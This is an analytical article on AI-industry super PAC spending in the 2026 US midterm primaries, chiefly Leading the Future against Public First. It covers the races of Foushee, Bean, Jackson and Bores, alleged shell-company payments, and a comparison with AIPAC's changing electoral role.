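Meta concentrated on state politics. It funded super PACs in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another focused on California's legislature. Meta has an interest in state policy because it owns data centre campuses in Texas, where officials disagree over whether to regulate such sites. Its super PACs try to influence the people who write state laws, whereas LTF wants Congress to override those laws.

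Democratic organisers founded the Guardrails Alliance, a small super PAC backed by tech workers. It wants strong safety rules and workers' rights, and opposes what it sees as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. Its aims are close to Casar's, but it had less than $400,000 at the end of June. A pledge to refuse money from anyone in the AI industry might also rule out its help, depending on where its donors work.

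Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, also started a super PAC, You Can Push Back, which spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores.

### How much each side raised and spent

The totals in news reports vary a lot, mainly because they stop at different dates and cover different groups.

| Network or group | Date | Raised | Spent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF's super PACs | 31 December 2025 | $50.8 million | – | Bloomberg Government |
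| LTF with its nonprofits, by its own account | 31 December 2025 | $125 million | – | NOTUS |
| LTF's super PACs | Mid-June 2026 | More than $75 million | $23.5 million | Michigan Public |
| LTF's super PACs | 22 November 2026 | $80.8 million | $37.3 million | Citation Needed |
| Public First's super PACs | Mid-June 2026 | – | $16.6 million | Michigan Public |
| Public First Action, by its own account | 30 June 2026 | More than $80 million | – | Axios |
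| Meta-backed PAC, Texas state races | Spring 2026 | – | More than $1.2 million | The Texas Tribune |
| All AI super PACs, congressional races | 5 November 2026 | – | $79 million | Stan |

The $80.8 million total for LTF is probably about $5 million too high. It includes $5.5 million for Think Big, but NOTUS reported that all of that except Conway's $500,000 came from LTF's lead super PAC, whose income is already in the total. The donors' gifts add up to about $75.9 million.

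It would be easy to conclude that LTF far outspent its opponents. It had $31.5 million in its main account at the end of June, while Public First's three super PACs had about $2 million between them. Axios concluded that groups focused on AI safety were far behind in fundraising. But Public First keeps much of its money in its nonprofit and moves it to the super PACs when they need it. By 26 June, groups that favour stronger rules had spent nearly $28 million and LTF's side had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). (That is slightly less than Michigan Public's figure for LTF from a few days earlier, so the two outlets' sources must count differently.)

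LTF's $37.3 million is a little under half of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent in total. LTF finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, so it could start the next one without raising more money.

### The Fairshake model

LTF modelled itself on Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, and Vlasto is a spokesman for both. Fairshake built up a huge fund for the 2024 elections. It used the money to punish candidates who wanted tighter rules and to help allies or possible allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

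Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. When he lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". It also spent small amounts on many candidates who were going to win anyway. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026), this rewards politicians loyal to the industry and gives the super PAC an impressive win rate. Fairshake claimed to have won 91% of its races in 2024.

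The super PACs' advertisements usually don't mention AI. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" without mentioning AI. Think Big told voters in Utah that they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he had fought back against MAGA. The same donors paid for both messages. Both examples come from Koltai (2026), *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a study of more than 300 online video advertising campaigns. Most of the AI super PACs' advertisements in Texas did not mention the technology, and the names of Public First's super PACs don't indicate a connection to AI either.

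AI companies have an obvious reason not to mention AI in their political advertisements. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. An advertisement about taxes or Donald Trump is more likely to win votes than one about AI.

The spending can reward or frighten politicians, however, only if they know who paid. LTF announces its endorsements to reporters, and in January Moffatt and Vlasto promised help to candidates "who grasp the stakes". The spending works best when politicians know about the AI money and voters do not. Casar's campaign to make LTF toxic threatens this, because a candidate gains less from a friendly advertisement if voters learn who paid for it and dislike the funder.

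Experts disagree about how much influence such spending buys. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that spends heavily on elections and may be afraid to anger it. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, said the AI super PACs mostly support people who already agree with them, and that new members may have little say over policy. Both could be right, because LTF could discourage others from proposing strict rules even if it doesn't change the minds of the people it helps. White told Michigan Public that one junior member such as Bores would have had little effect on AI law, and that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates.

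The threat depends on the super PAC's record in close races, and Fairshake's was much worse in 2026. Its spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. It spent about half of its $154.5 million backing losers. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

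### The Delaware companies

LTF's super PACs report their donors, but it is much harder to find out whom they pay. In its May 2026 complaint, Campaign Legal Center alleged that Think Big and American Mission were using two shell companies to hide whom they were paying. Think Big had sent about $6.5 million, or 97% of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had sent more than $4.1 million, or 94%, to Summit Ridge Media Group.

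Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and listed mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and the centre found no clients outside the LTF network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for many services, including polling, television advertising, text messages and consulting.

By late October 2026, the payments had grown to $21.3 million for Lantern and $17.4 million for Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's article. The total of $38.7 million is well over the "more than $30 million" usually given in accounts of the allegation.

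A super PAC may pay one company that then hires others, and it normally does not have to list the subcontractors. The FEC has allowed this since 1983 if the contractor is separate from the political committee, negotiates with it at arm's length and expects to have other clients. The centre argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail this test and only pass money on. Some precedents support the centre. In one, Woody Jenkins's 1996 Senate campaign hid its dealings with a phone bank contractor linked to the white supremacist David Duke by paying the contractor through its media firm, and the FEC treated this as a violation. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against another PAC, so the centre could not be sure of winning.

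The Campaign Legal Center suggests two possible motives for secrecy in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Contractors may not want the public to know they work for opponents of AI regulation. They may also fear losing business, because politicians press consultants to work for only one party and Leading the Future (LTF) helps both.

The secrecy could also make it harder to enforce the ban on coordination. A campaign and a super PAC can share plans through a consultant who works for both, and the public cannot spot the link if the super PAC's reports omit the consultant's name. The centre does not allege that this happened.

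LTF told Wired that its tactics were legal, and it did not respond to The Intercept, which published Sledge's article. No authority has found that LTF broke the law. In late October the FEC had too few commissioners to act on the complaint, so it did not rule before the election.

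## What did AI money do in the Democratic primaries?

Sledge found that LTF and Public First spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries of both parties. Most of the debate over the money's effect on Democratic primaries concerns four House races, one in North Carolina, two in Illinois and one in Manhattan. Democrats were favoured to hold all four seats, so the primary winners would probably go to Congress.

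### North Carolina: Foushee against Allam

Valerie Foushee, who later introduced the AI tax bill with Casar, defended her seat on 3 March against Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner. The Congressional Progressive Caucus endorsed Foushee, who is a member, while Bernie Sanders and Justice Democrats, a group that supports progressive challengers, backed Allam. Foushee had beaten Allam easily in 2022, when AIPAC spent almost $2.5 million to help her, but had since promised to refuse AIPAC's support.

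Until ten days before the vote, outside groups were mostly helping Allam. American Priorities, the super PAC that later supported Claire Valdez in New York, had spent about $600,000 to support her, and other progressive groups had spent nearly $500,000, according to Dayen (2026) in The American Prospect. Then Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent about $270,000 for Foushee over the weekend of 21 February. By 26 February its total had passed $1.5 million, including $800,000 in roughly a day, according to a complaint from Allam's supporters in Justice Democrats' *Don't let an AI super PAC buy this election* (2026). Its final total was $1.62 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. That was about three times what Foushee's own campaign had raised by 11 February.

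Late in the race, Article One, a PAC with no known link to AI, also spent $600,000 for Foushee, and American Priorities raised its spending for Allam to nearly $1 million. On these figures, outside groups spent around $2.3 million for Foushee and $1.5 million for Allam. Without the AI network's money, Allam would have had more than twice as much outside support as Foushee.

Andrabi (2026) writes in *AI Is the New AIPAC* that none of the ads for Foushee mentioned AI. They presented her as a fighter against Trump and his immigration enforcement agency, ICE. Andrabi works for Justice Democrats, so he had a stake in the race, but his description fits what the AI super PACs did elsewhere. Dayen reported that Foushee had rewritten the red box on her website to attack Allam for benefiting from "more than a million dollars in dark money spending" and to say that Foushee "can't be bought".

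Allam talked about AI constantly. A developer wanted to build a large data centre near the town of Apex, and hundreds of residents had signed a letter asking the candidates to oppose it and reject the industry's super PAC money. Allam supported Sanders's proposal for a national halt to new data centres, while Foushee said that she did not support the Apex project but that local leaders should decide. Allam's last ad linked Foushee's AI backers to the war with Iran, because the US military had reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in its strikes.

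Foushee beat Allam by about 1,200 votes, 49.2% to 48.2%, according to Particle's *Foushee Edges Allam in NC-4 Democratic Primary After Progressive Challenger Concedes*. Allam could have asked for a recount but conceded. "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress," she wrote, as quoted in NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

She may be right that the money decided the race. Allam would have won if about 600 people had switched to her from Foushee, and $1.6 million of advertising could plausibly have moved that many. But a lot of other things could have too, and some of Allam's supporters blamed Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Zohran Mamdani, who had both declined to endorse her.

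The timing of the votes casts doubt on how much the AI money helped Foushee. The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026) reports that Foushee did far better than Allam in early and postal voting, while Allam surged ahead among in-person voters in Wake County, where the Apex data centre would go. North Carolina opens early voting more than two weeks before a primary, so some of Foushee's lead came from people who voted before the AI network had spent anything. Allam gained ground at the end, when voters had seen the most advertising against her interests. The advertisements may have done little, or they may have prevented a larger swing to Allam. The attack on Iran came on the weekend before election day, so it could also explain why late voters preferred her.

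Comparing the result with 2022 doesn't show what effect the AI money had, either. Foushee did much worse with AI money in 2026 than with AIPAC's in 2022, but this time Allam had a large super PAC supporting her and a war to campaign against.

"Bought" also suggests that Foushee would now do what the AI industry wants. In her victory statement she promised to regulate AI, which Public First says it wants. On AI, the two candidates differed most sharply over data centres, and the advertisements left that difference out.

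### Illinois: one win and one loss

Two weeks later, LTF tried to return two former members to the House. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $2.57 million on them, according to Citation Needed. Melissa Bean won the primary in the 8th District, and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost in the 2nd.

Bean, a former investment banker, ran for an open seat against several opponents, including Junaid Ahmed, whom Justice Democrats supported. Think Big spent $1.14 million supporting her. Common Dreams reported that cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups also helped her, and credited the combined support with giving her the edge over Ahmed.

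Pro-Israel spending on Bean was probably much larger than LTF's. Elect Chicago Women, a group aligned with AIPAC, spent $9.8 million on Bean and another Illinois candidate, state senator Laura Fine, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers*. Axios doesn't say how much went to each, but if even an eighth was spent on Bean, Elect Chicago Women spent more on her than Think Big did. LTF backed a winner in Bean, but there is no good reason to give it most of the credit.

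Think Big spent $1.43 million supporting Jackson, more than it spent to support anyone else, but he lost to Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner. Jackson, the son of the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, had been out of Congress for nearly 14 years and had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. He told voters that he wanted his district, which has many poor neighbourhoods, to take part in the AI revolution from the start.

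In that race, Miller's campaign reported at least $875,000 from people who had given to AIPAC or its super PAC since 2023. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, spent more than $800,000 attacking another rival, Robert Peters, a progressive state legislator who had supported rules for the industry. The attacks on Peters could have helped Jackson, who lost, as well as Miller.

Sources also disagree about whether the two AI networks opposed each other in Illinois. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, reported for the Associated Press that Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $1 million against Jackson. This is probably a mistake, because Transformer records no AI super PAC spending against him, and Citation Needed found that Think Big was the only AI-focused PAC active in the state's races.

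Brown's article also reported that the AI and crypto industries had "mostly lost" in Illinois. That is accurate for crypto. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, spent more than $10 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate, and nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who won a House primary in Chicago. The AI super PACs accounted for only about an eighth of the nearly $20 million, and the AI industry won one of its two races in the state.

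As elsewhere, the groups' advertisements focused on fighting Trump and rarely mentioned AI or crypto. Adam Green, co-founder of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, complained that corporate money was making industry-friendly candidates look like fearless progressives. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, said that voters got no clear signal about who was progressive or moderate on AI. If he is right, many people who voted against Jackson would not have associated him with AI money, so his defeat is weak evidence of how voters felt about it.

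### New York: how Alex Bores became the target

In October 2025, Bores, a 35-year-old state assembly member with a degree in computer science, entered the race to succeed retiring Rep. Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th District. The district covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any in the country. Bores's main rivals were George Conway; Micah Lasher, also a state assembly member; and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy.

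LTF objected to Bores because of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, one of the first state laws in the country on AI safeguards and incident reports. Bores sponsored it and resisted the industry's efforts to weaken it. California has a comparable law, SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026). California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, after Anthropic lobbied for a version that would penalise companies for causing harm but leave them more freedom in how they prevent it. The RAISE Act is therefore fairly mild compared with what some legislators have proposed. LTF nonetheless called Bores's work on AI ideological, and its donor Joe Lonsdale accused him of trying to "harass and slow us down".

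Bores expected LTF to attack him on something other than AI, because polls showed that most people wanted AI safety rules. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) judged him mostly right. Think Big's first advertisement, in December 2025, did criticise the RAISE Act. It warned that laws like this would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", Michigan Public reported. The second, six weeks later, attacked Bores for his past work at Palantir, a company many Democrats dislike because it works with the immigration authorities. Bores says he resigned over the company's work with those authorities. His campaign sent Think Big a legal letter accusing it of making false statements.

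LTF criticised Bores for working at a company that Lonsdale, one of LTF's own donors, had helped build. Bores's work there is therefore very unlikely to have been the reason LTF opposed him.

Public First began defending Bores in February. Its Democratic arm started with $450,000, after LTF's side had spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The arm's advertisements defended Bores over Palantir, according to Political Bytes (2026). Much of the fight between the two AI networks was therefore about immigration.

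The networks' spending grew as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $1.2 million | $450,000 |
| March | $1.95 million | $602,000 |
| 9 June | $6.5 million | $3.9 million |
| Final total | $8.2 million | $15.0 million |

The February and June figures for LTF's side come from Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) and an earlier filing in the same series. The June figure for the other side comes from Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). The March figures are from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, and the final totals are from Transformer's tracker as of 1 December.

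Public First's network spent about $11 million of its $15 million in the last two weeks. Until then, LTF had outspent it throughout the campaign. Other committees made up some of the difference, including Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back and the smaller Dream NYC, which had spent about $580,000 by early June, according to Transformer.

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign. Transformer counted $186,000 from people at Anthropic and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores.

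### Why the totals for New York differ

News reports give totals for this race of anything from $15 million to $27 million, because they count different groups on different dates.

Michigan Public reported the lowest figure the day before the vote: groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent "more than $15 million" in total for and against Bores. This figure is easy to confuse with Transformer's later total of about $15 million, which covers Jobs and Democracy PAC alone.

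Sledge gives a total of $21.3 million for the two networks, counting both sides. If LTF's share was $8.2 million, Public First's would be $13.1 million. That matches the "roughly $13 million" NOTUS reported on primary night in *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Transformer's two totals add up to $23.2 million, $1.9 million more than Sledge's.

Late or corrected filings could explain the gap. After the FEC raised concerns about late reports, Jobs and Democracy PAC promised in its *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)* (2026) to file on time in future. It also explained that, because of a software problem, one report still listed a refunded advertising purchase at its original price. The letter concerns spending before 4 June and does not say which candidate the refunded advertisement was for, so it does not show which total is right. Public First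 probably spent between $13 million and $15 million on Bores.

The highest figure, $27 million, covers more groups. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) combines $8 million from LTF with $19 million from every super PAC that supported Bores on AI safety grounds. The title attributes the full amount to the two companies, but the $19 million includes Larsen's money.

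These totals exclude the $10 million that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, spent to help Lasher. With that money, outside spending came to around $37 million, with about $19 million on Bores's side and about $18 million spent attacking him or promoting Lasher. The two sides were nearly even, so being outspent does not explain Bores's loss, and he did not have the two-to-one advantage that the AI figures alone imply.

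### Why did Lasher win?

Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind, and Schlossberg was a distant third.

AI policy is a poor explanation for the result, because the two leading candidates largely agreed on it. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a temporary halt to building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. A voter who wanted strict AI rules could have picked either candidate. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

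Lasher had other advantages, including endorsements from Bloomberg, New York Governor Kathy Hochul, and Nadler, for whom he had once worked. West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026) reported that Bores had strong support from unions, but most of the Democratic establishment backed Lasher. Rogelberg wrote that people had expected Lasher to win.

Lasher also used the AI money against Bores. In a televised debate a few weeks before the vote, he said Bores was not telling voters about his help from Anthropic and a crypto billionaire, meaning Larsen. Schlossberg argued that tech companies would welcome the kind of regulation Bores wanted, since it would leave too much power in their hands, according to Fortune (2026). Bores accused his rivals of spreading disinformation. According to Newsday, he argued elsewhere that the race was a contest of two ideologies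 rather than two companies, and that teachers, tech workers and progressive activists had all taken his side.

Bores's defence is reasonable. LTF attacked him first, and a candidate facing millions of dollars of attack ads has little reason to turn away a group that wants to answer them. Even so, Lasher could now make a fair point about billionaires' money to voters who had first heard that Bores was the industry's victim. No one can say how many votes Bores lost as a result, and Lasher's attack would have been stronger if he had not had Bloomberg's $10 million behind him.

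LTF may even have helped Bores at first. Its attacks had been running for about five months before he bought his first advertisement on 11 May, and by then he was one of the front-runners, according to The Verge (2026). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which supports AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before LTF became involved. A March poll released by Public First Action put him at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. Neither source is neutral, but the timing fits their account. An unknown candidate in a field of eight needs attention, and LTF's attacks gave the press a reason to cover Bores for months.

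Bores said he had never planned to run mainly on AI, and his campaign repeatedly told The Verge that AI safety was not meant to be the centre of his candidacy. The Verge concluded that the super PACs had forced the AI safety label on him. On primary night he told supporters that some of the most powerful people on the planet had decided to make an example of him. He called AI "the fight of our time". Brad Carson of Public First later said he would welcome another race like Bores's because it had drawn attention to AI safety.

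Public First had an interest in saying this, having spent at least $13 million on a losing candidate. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. LTF did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework. The winner had also sponsored the law that LTF had attacked Bores over.

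LTF may still have deterred other politicians, which Kovacevich and White both think was part of its purpose. A legislator who saw Bores lose might take the warning seriously even if Nadler's endorsement contributed more to his loss. Another might notice that Bores started out obscure and nearly won, and that a rival network spent far more defending him than LTF spent attacking him. Nobody knows yet which lesson politicians have drawn.

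### What can four primaries show?

The networks' overall records look much better than their results in these contests. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates LTF had supported, from both parties, had won their primaries. Two had not yet had theirs, and only Jackson had lost. Every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores.

Like Fairshake's win rate in 2024, these records are weak evidence of what the money did, because the groups mostly picked likely winners. Transformer's *Think Big* page lists 16 Democrats whom the super PAC supported over the whole campaign, and 11 of them were sitting members of Congress. Incumbents rarely lose primaries. If, for example, 95% of them win, a super PAC that supported 20 incumbents would expect 19 victories even if it bought no advertisements.

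In close races, AI money can instead look useless even when it moves a lot of votes, because a group may save its biggest efforts for candidates in trouble. Public First spent heavily on Foushee when she was in danger of losing and on Bores when he had a chance of winning. Comparing candidates who received AI money with those who did not could therefore overstate or understate its effect.

Measuring the effect of AI money requires knowing how each race would have gone without the advertisements. A researcher could compare many similar candidates, some with AI money behind them and some without, or compare voters in the same district who saw different amounts of advertising. Four contests are far too few for the first comparison, especially when crypto groups, pro-Israel groups, progressive super PACs and a former mayor were also spending in them. Andrabi pointed out that many of the billionaires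 who fund the crypto super PACs also fund the AI ones, so even a careful study might struggle to separate the two industries' influence.

The contests rule out the strongest claims on both sides, that AI money is enough to win a seat and that accepting its help ruins a Democrat in a primary. Jackson and Bores lost despite having more of it behind them than almost any other candidate. Bean won comfortably and is now close to returning to Congress, and Foushee survived even though Allam spent the last days of the campaign telling voters who was paying for the advertisements.

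Rep. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, told Axios that candidates like to campaign against this kind of spending, but he doubted many voters were moved by it. Allam's narrow loss suggests that some were. However, her result is not a test of Casar's later argument that refusing super PAC help wins votes, because American Priorities spent nearly $1 million supporting her. Lasher is the only one of the four winners who campaigned against AI money, and a different billionaire's super PAC supported him.

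## Why compare AI money with AIPAC, and does the comparison hold?

When Casar said that progressives had worked hard to make LTF "as toxic as AIPAC", he was comparing LTF to a group that many Democrats had already publicly rejected. By autumn 2026, several of the party's likely presidential candidates had promised not to take AIPAC's money, and AIPAC was hiding its role in some Democratic primaries. Critics of the AI industry hoped Democrats would reject LTF too.

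### How AIPAC came to spend on elections

AIPAC lobbies Congress for a stronger alliance between the United States and Israel. It dates from the early 1950s and for about 60 years did not endorse candidates or give them money. It courted both parties and still describes itself as bipartisan. Its spokeswoman said it was fighting for "the most pro-Israel bipartisan Congress possible", according to the Washington Examiner's *How AIPAC’s spending strategy evolved* (2026).

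In December 2021, AIPAC set up an ordinary PAC and a super PAC called the United Democracy Project (UDP). Howard Kohr, then its chief executive, said AIPAC wanted to defend its friends and "send a message to detractors" (Michigan Public, *AIPAC didn't always spend on campaigns*, 2026). In 2022, AIPAC supported 365 candidates from both parties with more than $17 million. UDP spent another $26 million that cycle, almost all of it in Democratic primaries, according to Sludge (2024).

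UDP's best-known victories came in 2024, when two House Democrats who had criticised Israel's war in Gaza lost their primaries. UDP spent $14.6 million to defeat Jamaal Bowman of New York and $8.6 million to defeat Cori Bush of Missouri, counting both attacks on them and support for their challengers.

Progressives objected that Republican donors were helping choose Democratic nominees. Centrists also objected, because AIPAC had endorsed dozens of Republicans who voted against certifying the 2020 presidential election. AIPAC can fairly reply that it also opposes Republicans. Axios reported that in May 2026, pro-Israel groups spent nearly $8 million to unseat Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who opposes aid to Israel.

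### How its support became a liability

In *It's so over for AIPAC*, Yglesias (2026) argues that AIPAC's money used to work because most voters sympathised with Israel. A candidate could complain about the Israel lobby, but few voters saw anything wrong with it. AIPAC's preferred candidate could take the money and advertise on whatever subject voters cared about.

The wars in Gaza and Iran removed that protection. In 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 60% of American adults had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier. In February, Gallup found that more Americans sympathised with the Palestinians (41%) than with the Israelis (36%), for the first time in more than 20 years of asking.

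Democratic voters began to hold AIPAC's support against candidates. In 2025, the polling firm Upswing Strategies surveyed 850 Democratic voters in congressional districts across four states, and 48% agreed that they "could never support" a candidate funded by AIPAC or the pro-Israel lobby, according to ScheerPost (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Gaza conflict drives some AIPAC-backed Democrats to reject 2026 cash* reported that three House Democrats who had accepted AIPAC's support, including Valerie Foushee, pledged that summer to refuse it. Sen. Cory Booker of New Jersey, who had received donations as recently as December 2025, later made the same pledge. So did Ruben Gallego, who had earlier told NOTUS that he would take money from anyone willing to help him beat Republicans.

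Progressive groups had been asking for such promises since March 2024, when 25 of them launched the Reject AIPAC coalition. They planned to spend at least $1 million defending members of Congress whom AIPAC was trying to unseat, according to The Intercept's *The Left Is Finally Building a Response to AIPAC* (2024). The 19th (2024) reported that they also circulated a pledge asking members to turn down AIPAC's support and affirm their support for Palestinian rights.

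Andrabi, whose group Justice Democrats belongs to the coalition, directly credits it for AIPAC's loss of standing. That probably gives the coalition too much credit. Bowman and Bush both lost after it began its work, and opinion shifted most as the war went on. Ken Toltz, a former AIPAC employee, told Michigan Public that AIPAC had poisoned its own brand by moving into campaign spending. Before 2022, he said, hardly one person in a thousand had heard of it. The coalition contributed by giving candidates a simple promise to make once voters were ready to reward it.

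Even then, the promise did not always matter. In Michigan's Democratic Senate primary in August 2026, UDP spent about $31 million trying to stop Abdul El-Sayed, who made AIPAC a central issue and beat Rep. Haley Stevens. *Ask her about why AIPAC spent $30 million* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked Stevens twice about the group, she spoke for more than 800 words without mentioning it. But Adrian Hemond, a Michigan strategist, told Cappelletti that AIPAC did not influence the votes of the overwhelming majority of primary voters. In New Hampshire, two Democrats for whom AIPAC raised money beat opponents who accused Israel of genocide.

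### Neutral names in Illinois

AIPAC responded by hiding its name. In February 2026, its super PAC, UDP, gave $5.3 million to two new committees in Illinois, Elect Chicago Women and Affordable Chicago Now. The committees were active in four House primaries, and their preferred candidates won two, according to *The Pro-Israel Super PAC Cinematic Universe* (Dayen, 2026).

Affordable Chicago Now spent nearly $4.4 million promoting Donna Miller, with ads about the cost of living and immigration. That was about three times the AI money spent on Jesse Jackson Jr., the LTF-backed candidate she defeated. Elect Chicago Women, a pro-Israel committee, spent about $3.9 million on Melissa Bean, more than three times as much as LTF did. Both dollar figures come from Bumgarner (2026), *AIPAC Went Undercover in 2026. These Democrats Kept Cashing the Checks*.

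Illinois voted on a Tuesday, and the filings that listed UDP as a donor came out that Friday. Before the vote, Miller told a Chicago radio station that AIPAC had not given her any campaign contributions. That could be literally true, because neither UDP nor Affordable Chicago Now could legally contribute to her campaign.

Dayen found that by the end of May, UDP and its ally DMFI had passed almost $8 million to nine other groups, mostly without disclosure until voting was over. Some of these groups were well established in the party. DMFI gave $500,000 to Women Vote, the super PAC of EMILYs List, which helps elect women who support abortion rights. Few Democrats would want to turn away EMILYs List, though they could easily denounce a newly formed committee.

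### What AIPAC gave up in October

On 21 October, 13 days before the election, AIPAC announced that it would stop endorsing candidates, giving them PAC money, and collecting and forwarding donations for individual candidates (earmarking). Its super PAC, UDP, would continue operating.

AIPAC told members in a letter that the change would create a more "nimble political operation" and let it expand giving by individuals, according to The Jewish Press' *AIPAC Says it Will Stop Endorsing, Making Direct Political Donations* (2026). Its spokeswoman said members had given candidates more than $90 million during the election cycle and would give more. AIPAC also noted that many lawmakers now refuse money from all special interest PACs, so its own PAC will give to other political organisations instead.

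These reasons are plausible, but every part of the change also removes AIPAC's name from a candidate's record. Candidates must label an earmarked donation as money that came through AIPAC. If a member sends the same amount directly at AIPAC's request, the donation doesn't carry that label. AIPAC will also stop publishing a list of endorsed candidates, which their opponents could quote.

The announcement did not satisfy those who want AIPAC out of elections. In *AIPAC Isn’t Retreating. Here’s How It’s Already Shaping the Next Congress*, Lacy (2026) found that AIPAC or UDP had spent money on 333 of the 473 seats up for election and that their candidates still won far more often than they lost. As with LTF, this win rate is weak evidence of influence. Dany Bahar, an economist at Brown University, told Michigan Public that AIPAC's win rate was about average for a single-issue group, though it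 spent more than most.

UDP's spending had also kept growing, from $26 million in its first cycle to $37.9 million in 2024 and about $62 million by August 2026. *AIPAC halts candidate donations and endorsements just weeks out from US midterms* (Cregor, 2026) gives a lower figure of $53.5 million up to the end of September, but that covers only independent expenditures, so it probably leaves out the money UDP passed to other committees.

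Yglesias declared AIPAC finished, while Lacy considers it weakened but still dominant. Lacy is closer to right about the money, but Yglesias is right that AIPAC can no longer use its name to help a Democrat in a primary. If Casar makes LTF as toxic as AIPAC, LTF's donors will probably keep spending under other names.

### How the tactic moved to AI

Andrabi published *AI Is the New AIPAC* in The Nation on 24 March 2026, three weeks after Foushee narrowly beat the challenger his group supported. He compared lobbies to a hydra, which grows two heads when someone cuts off one. He argued that AI companies had copied AIPAC by hiding behind vaguely named super PACs and flooding primaries with ads about unrelated subjects, and that the left should treat the AI, crypto and pro-Israel lobbies as the same threat.

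Two days later, Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York asked politicians, "especially Dems", to pledge not to take AI money. She wrote on social media that Democrats who took it would lose authority and trust, and that the money would "end up being toxic anyway", the Latin Times reported. Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative running for Congress, agreed, according to Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal*. Ocasio-Cortez made her appeal six months before Casar's, and hers was broader because she made no exception for donors who want regulation.

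In June, Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, a website that uses FEC filings to show which candidates LTF supports or attacks. At launch, it listed 21 races and 13 endorsements. Common Dreams noted that LTF's three biggest beneficiaries at that point were all Democrats: Jackson, Bean and Rep. Ritchie Torres of New York. The site did not track Public First, so its criticism was aimed at LTF rather than at AI money in general.

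### How publicity can make a donation backfire

A super PAC helps a candidate if its advertisements win more votes than the candidate loses by being associated with it. The loss depends on how many of the candidate's supporters find out who paid and how many of those object strongly enough to vote for someone else. Activists can make more supporters aware of the donor, but they have less control over how many object, which depends on what voters think of the donor's cause.

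Here is an example with invented numbers. A candidate has 30,000 supporters before a super PAC's advertisements win over another 2,000 people.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Supporters who know who paid | Share of them who leave | Votes lost | Net effect of the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little publicity | 3,000 | 1 in 10 | 300 | +1,700 |
| Wide publicity | 24,000 | 1 in 10 | 2,400 | −400 |
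| Wide publicity, but few voters object | 24,000 | 1 in 50 | 480 | +1,520 |
| Donor hidden until after the vote | 0 | 1 in 10 | 0 | +2,000 |

With little publicity, the super PAC's support is clearly worth having, but it becomes harmful once more than two-thirds of the candidate's supporters know about it. Reject AIPAC tried to use publicity in roughly this way to make support harmful, and AI Money Watch is meant to do the same.

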